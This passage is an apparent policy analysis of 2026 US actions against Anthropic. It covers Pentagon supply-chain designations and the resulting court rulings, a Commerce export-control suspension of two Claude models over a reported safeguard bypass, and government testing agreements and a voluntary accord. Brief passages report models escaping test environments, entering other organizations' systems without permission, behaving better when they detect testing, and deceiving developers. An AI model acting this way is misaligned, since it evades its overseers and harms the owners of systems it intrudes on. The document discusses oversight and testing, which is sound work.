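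### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of the military code, out of concern that global supply chains left Pentagon systems open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them, but only after finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Companies can challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

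Government lawyers conceded in the California case that neither law supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they also said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider bans on March 26, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. Anthropic had to show, among other things, that its public criticism was a substantial motive, and Lin found evidence of this in the government's own statements. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo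 that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. It listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years without calling them a security risk, and even after the designation the White House discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

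Lin read section 3252 as targeting covert sabotage, which is very different from an open disagreement about a contract. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a later version, but conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

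The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not matter, because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. It also found any failure to give early notice harmless, because Anthropic had later put its case to the Pentagon and lost.

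Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" implies deliberate deception because it appears beside words such as "sabotage", so it does not describe a company that states its limits openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or be branded a threat.

Both courts can be right about the wording of their statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin's account seems more convincing for the measures as a whole, because a refused contract term cannot explain a ban on unrelated business. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever contract it signed, so signing would not have removed the supposed danger. The refusal is a more plausible reason for the exclusion from Pentagon systems, which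 was all the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). For now, the designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

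### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's best argument is democratic. Voters choose the president, Congress funds the military and courts can review what it does, but nobody elected Amodei. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that a military cannot base its plans on a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. As an example, Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. An officer facing an incoming attack could not wait for that call. The Pentagon also denied wanting either of the uses Anthropic forbade. Its spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal.

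Anthropic replies that the law permits more than people assume. Agencies can legally buy location records and other personal data about Americans. Analysts never had time to combine such records into a profile of every citizen, but an AI system could. Some of the main American limits on autonomous weapons come from a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite, so a promise to stay within the law leaves it partly free to set its own limits. Anthropic also knows how Claude fails, and a company that considers its product unsafe for a task has good reason not to sell it for that task.

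These arguments are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. The military can insist on its terms, the developer can refuse them, and the two can part ways, as Anthropic had offered to do. The democratic argument justifies ending the contract but not punishing the company. The Pentagon did have one reason to go further, since its contractors might still build Claude into systems they sold to it. But Lin noted that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to handle it.

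Rozenshtein argues that Congress should have passed rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance. If it had, he thinks, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and the DPA threat would never have arisen. Legislation would bind every supplier and outlast any one defense secretary, and voters could see who had made the choice. It would not settle whether a particular model is reliable enough for a particular weapon, so Congress would also have to require tests.

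### Effects on safety

The dispute showed developers that insisting on safeguards can be expensive. Losing the Pentagon contract alone would have done Anthropic little harm. But the company estimated that the government's full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, because defense contractors would drop Claude too. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. The government has much more leverage over a developer when it can also get its contractors to drop that developer. Other developers will take that into account when deciding whether to insist on a limit.

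The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to safety training as well as usage policies. If a company "manipulates" its model by training it, whatever the motive, then training it to refuse dangerous requests might also count as manipulation. The court did not say that ordinary safety training makes a supplier a security risk, but a developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it not to train refusals into any model it hopes to sell to the Pentagon.

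The measures may also deter public criticism. In a brief to the California court, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. There is less evidence that anyone has stopped speaking out. The government pointed out that Anthropic kept speaking publicly and growing, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

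In his memo, Michael faulted Anthropic's leadership for questioning the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Developers have to ask such questions to learn how their models perform in the field and to correct failures, and they will ask less often if doing so makes them look disloyal.

The safeguard that the Pentagon rejected was modest. Anthropic's limits covered only two uses, and the company depended on the military to report violations. Amodei said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Iran, and that such a use would not have broken the limits.

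## Voluntary testing agreements and the June 2026 export-control order

In 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, other parts of the US government were testing Anthropic's newest models with the company's voluntary cooperation. Under a testing agreement, a developer lets government experts examine a model before its public release. In return, the developer gets help from people who know classified details about weapons and foreign hackers, and it earns some goodwill. Officials get to see the model without needing a new law. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market three days after their release. After that, it was hard to see any developer's cooperation as entirely voluntary.

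### The first testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department's standards agency, signed the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release, but no power to delay it. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

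The companies have gained from the arrangement. In 2025, CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Government experts can also help with tests that a company could not design alone. Much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so the Energy Department's nuclear security agency helped Anthropic develop a filter that recognizes dangerous questions about nuclear weapons.

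CAISI announced further agreements in May 2026 that allow it to test models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Chris Fall had just become its director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job within four days.

### The executive order of June 2

The White House took testing more seriously after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, because Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that President Trump planned to sign an executive order on May 21 but canceled the event because he disliked the text and feared it would slow American companies down. He signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony.

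BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the signed order allows the government up to 30 days of early access to each model, down from 90 in the May draft, and that some in the industry had wanted 14. For a company that replaces its best model every few months, 90 days could be longer than a product cycle.

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies to any "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to be covered. These tests measure a dangerous ability directly, which the compute threshold in the 2023 reporting order did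 not. But a developer cannot work out the cutoff in advance, and the definition leaves out biological weapons and loss of control.

A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If the model would be, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. This period ends when the partners get the model, so if the developer releases it in stages, officials have more time with it before the public gets it.

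The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines. It says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, which would have needed a basis in statute anyway. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials dragged out a review or chose partners unfairly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that officials might still use the early-access review to extract concessions.

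### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On June 12, at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting both models. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

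Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect immediately, without public notice or comment, and the government does not publish them. The public learned this letter's contents because Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later.

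The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Under the letter's terms, Anthropic would need a license to export or transfer either model, and giving a foreign person access counted as an export wherever that person was (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

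The directive reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's home country. Only citizens and lawful permanent residents are clearly outside the rule, so Anthropic had to lock out some of its own staff. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that those staff could have included researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

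Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality on short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone instead of blocking only foreigners. People usually open an account with an email address and never state their nationality, and anyone can hide their location with cheap software. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the company also could not stop an American from passing answers to a foreigner. *The Anthropic episode*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggests that officials wanted to deal with a safety problem and that export control was the only legal tool they had, so Commerce probably did not care about nationality for its own sake.

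### What the government and Anthropic said

Sacks, the former AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case. A trusted partner of both sides, later confirmed to be Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said the workaround made a cyber weapon usable and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. On this account, the directive was a last resort. An unnamed official also told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

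Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company described the bypass as narrow and said it had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if such a bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties.

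Anthropic's case is better documented on the technical question. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement left out, but every model the company tested could do the same. These are the company's own tests of its own product, but the government has not published evidence against them.

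The claim that Anthropic refused to act is harder to judge. Anthropic did not mention a request to pause or withdraw the model in either of its two statements. A company would need very good reasons to refuse such a request from its government when its model might be a cyber weapon. But officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. His remark made the directive look like part of the earlier feud, though it does not show why Commerce acted.

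*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless (2026), sets out the case for acting first and settling the technical facts later. Acting first makes sense when a delay could let an attacker in. But someone has to settle the facts afterward, and in this case the government and the company negotiated in private.

### How access returned

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Officials were probably more comfortable with Mythos 5 because they knew who would use it.

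Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

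Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It said it would work toward a shared, voluntary testing standard for the industry. It did not say whether Commerce had made these commitments a condition of lifting the controls. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick had praised "significant progress" and mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments, so the promises at least seem to have helped.

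### Whether access to a model is an export

Export controls fit a model's weights fairly well, because whoever has the weights can run the model. But Fable 5's users never received the weights. They only sent questions to Anthropic's servers and got answers back. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to regulate it.

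The government could argue that access amounts to a transfer because a rival can train its own model on thousands of a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

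Rozenshtein suggests a more promising theory, that a model's instructions for building a controlled cyberattack tool might count as "technology", which export rules define as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. This would justify controlling such instructions, but to ban all access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them, which was the point in dispute. The letter also named the two models without identifying particular outputs.

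The regulation on military intelligence is also an awkward basis for the directive, because it concerns a list of countries that includes China and Russia, while the directive applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Chinese intelligence officer. Commerce's position looks defensible for employees who handle the weights but weak for ordinary customers.

A court may never decide whether the government has the power to impose these controls. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have made the case moot. The government could then use the same power again without a court having ruled on it.

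### Testing under threat

OpenAI was the next company to launch a major model. On June 26, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman, who had planned a general release, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that a program is voluntary in name only if the government punishes companies that refuse its requests. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. Both seem to be right about the period after June 12. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2024 agreements without any such threat, so some cooperation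 would continue in any case. But a developer that is asked to wait by an official now has to consider what happened to Fable 5. A lawsuit would be little help because it can easily outlast a model's commercial life.

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished it in early August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that discussed it at the White House on August 4. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), and smaller developers complained that they could not see the rules. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether participating developers could share their models with foreign governments.

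Some secrecy makes sense because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them. But officials could keep the tests secret and still publish a rough screening threshold, as Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes. Developers would then at least know when to expect a review.

### What testers can learn in 30 days

Testers can measure many of a model's abilities in thirty days. They can give it hundreds of hacking tasks, compare it with earlier models and see whether it can break into a simulated network. They can learn much less about whether its safeguards will hold, because a weakness may take a very long time to find.

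Before Fable 5 launched, US and British government testers, private groups and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Amazon's researchers found a narrow bypass.

Suppose a weakness takes an average of 5,000 hours of skilled testing to find, and testers are equally likely to find it in any hour. A team that puts in 3,000 hours has about a 55% chance of missing it. If 2,000 skilled outsiders each spend ten hours on the released model, the chance that all of them miss it is below 2%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the discovery of a narrow bypass soon after release is weak evidence of careless testing. A 90-day review would help, but not as much as a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after release.

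Time is an even bigger problem in testing for behavior that a model shows only over long periods of work, such as deceiving its developer or hiding mistakes. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual. The June order's classified tests don't cover this long-term behavior, so any government testing of it depends on CAISI's separate agreements.

### The accord of September 29

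By September, several developers had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments or entered other organizations' systems without permission. Trump responded on September 29 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, a company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board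 receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord covers more than the June order because it includes alignment and still applies after release. An outside auditor could catch problems that a company's own staff overlook or prefer not to report. But the accord sets no penalties and creates no new regulatory duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

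Public promises can still have legal consequences. A company that falsely tells customers or investors it has independent audits could face claims that it deceived them. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The legal risk may make companies more honest about their audits, but it could also lead them to promise less.

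### Who reviews the government, and what Congress may do

Almost nobody outside the executive branch reviews these decisions. The NSA director applies a secret test under an unpublished framework. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual public-notice rules and ordinary court review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but it may have to do so without seeing the government's evidence. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could exploit this lack of review to hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or to give a political ally early access. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find such favoritism hard to detect.

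The think tank wants Congress to give the president a clear power to temporarily restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose its action, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. Such a law would probably face a free-speech challenge, because it would let officials block a model before its release. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film censorship only if censors decided quickly and a judge could promptly review their decisions. Similar protections would help an AI law survive.

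Several bills deal with parts of the problem. The bipartisan Great American AI Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. The FRONTIER Act, in its July text, defines a "critical safety incident" to include stolen weights, loss of control and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen Commerce's claim to control access to hosted models, but officials would still need a way to judge when a model is dangerous enough to restrict.

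Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Democratic majorities may be more willing to pass one, but Trump has so far preferred self-policing and could veto it. Congress can investigate without his signature, and WilmerHale expects more oversight early in the new session. Committees could demand the unpublished framework and the evidence behind the June directive.
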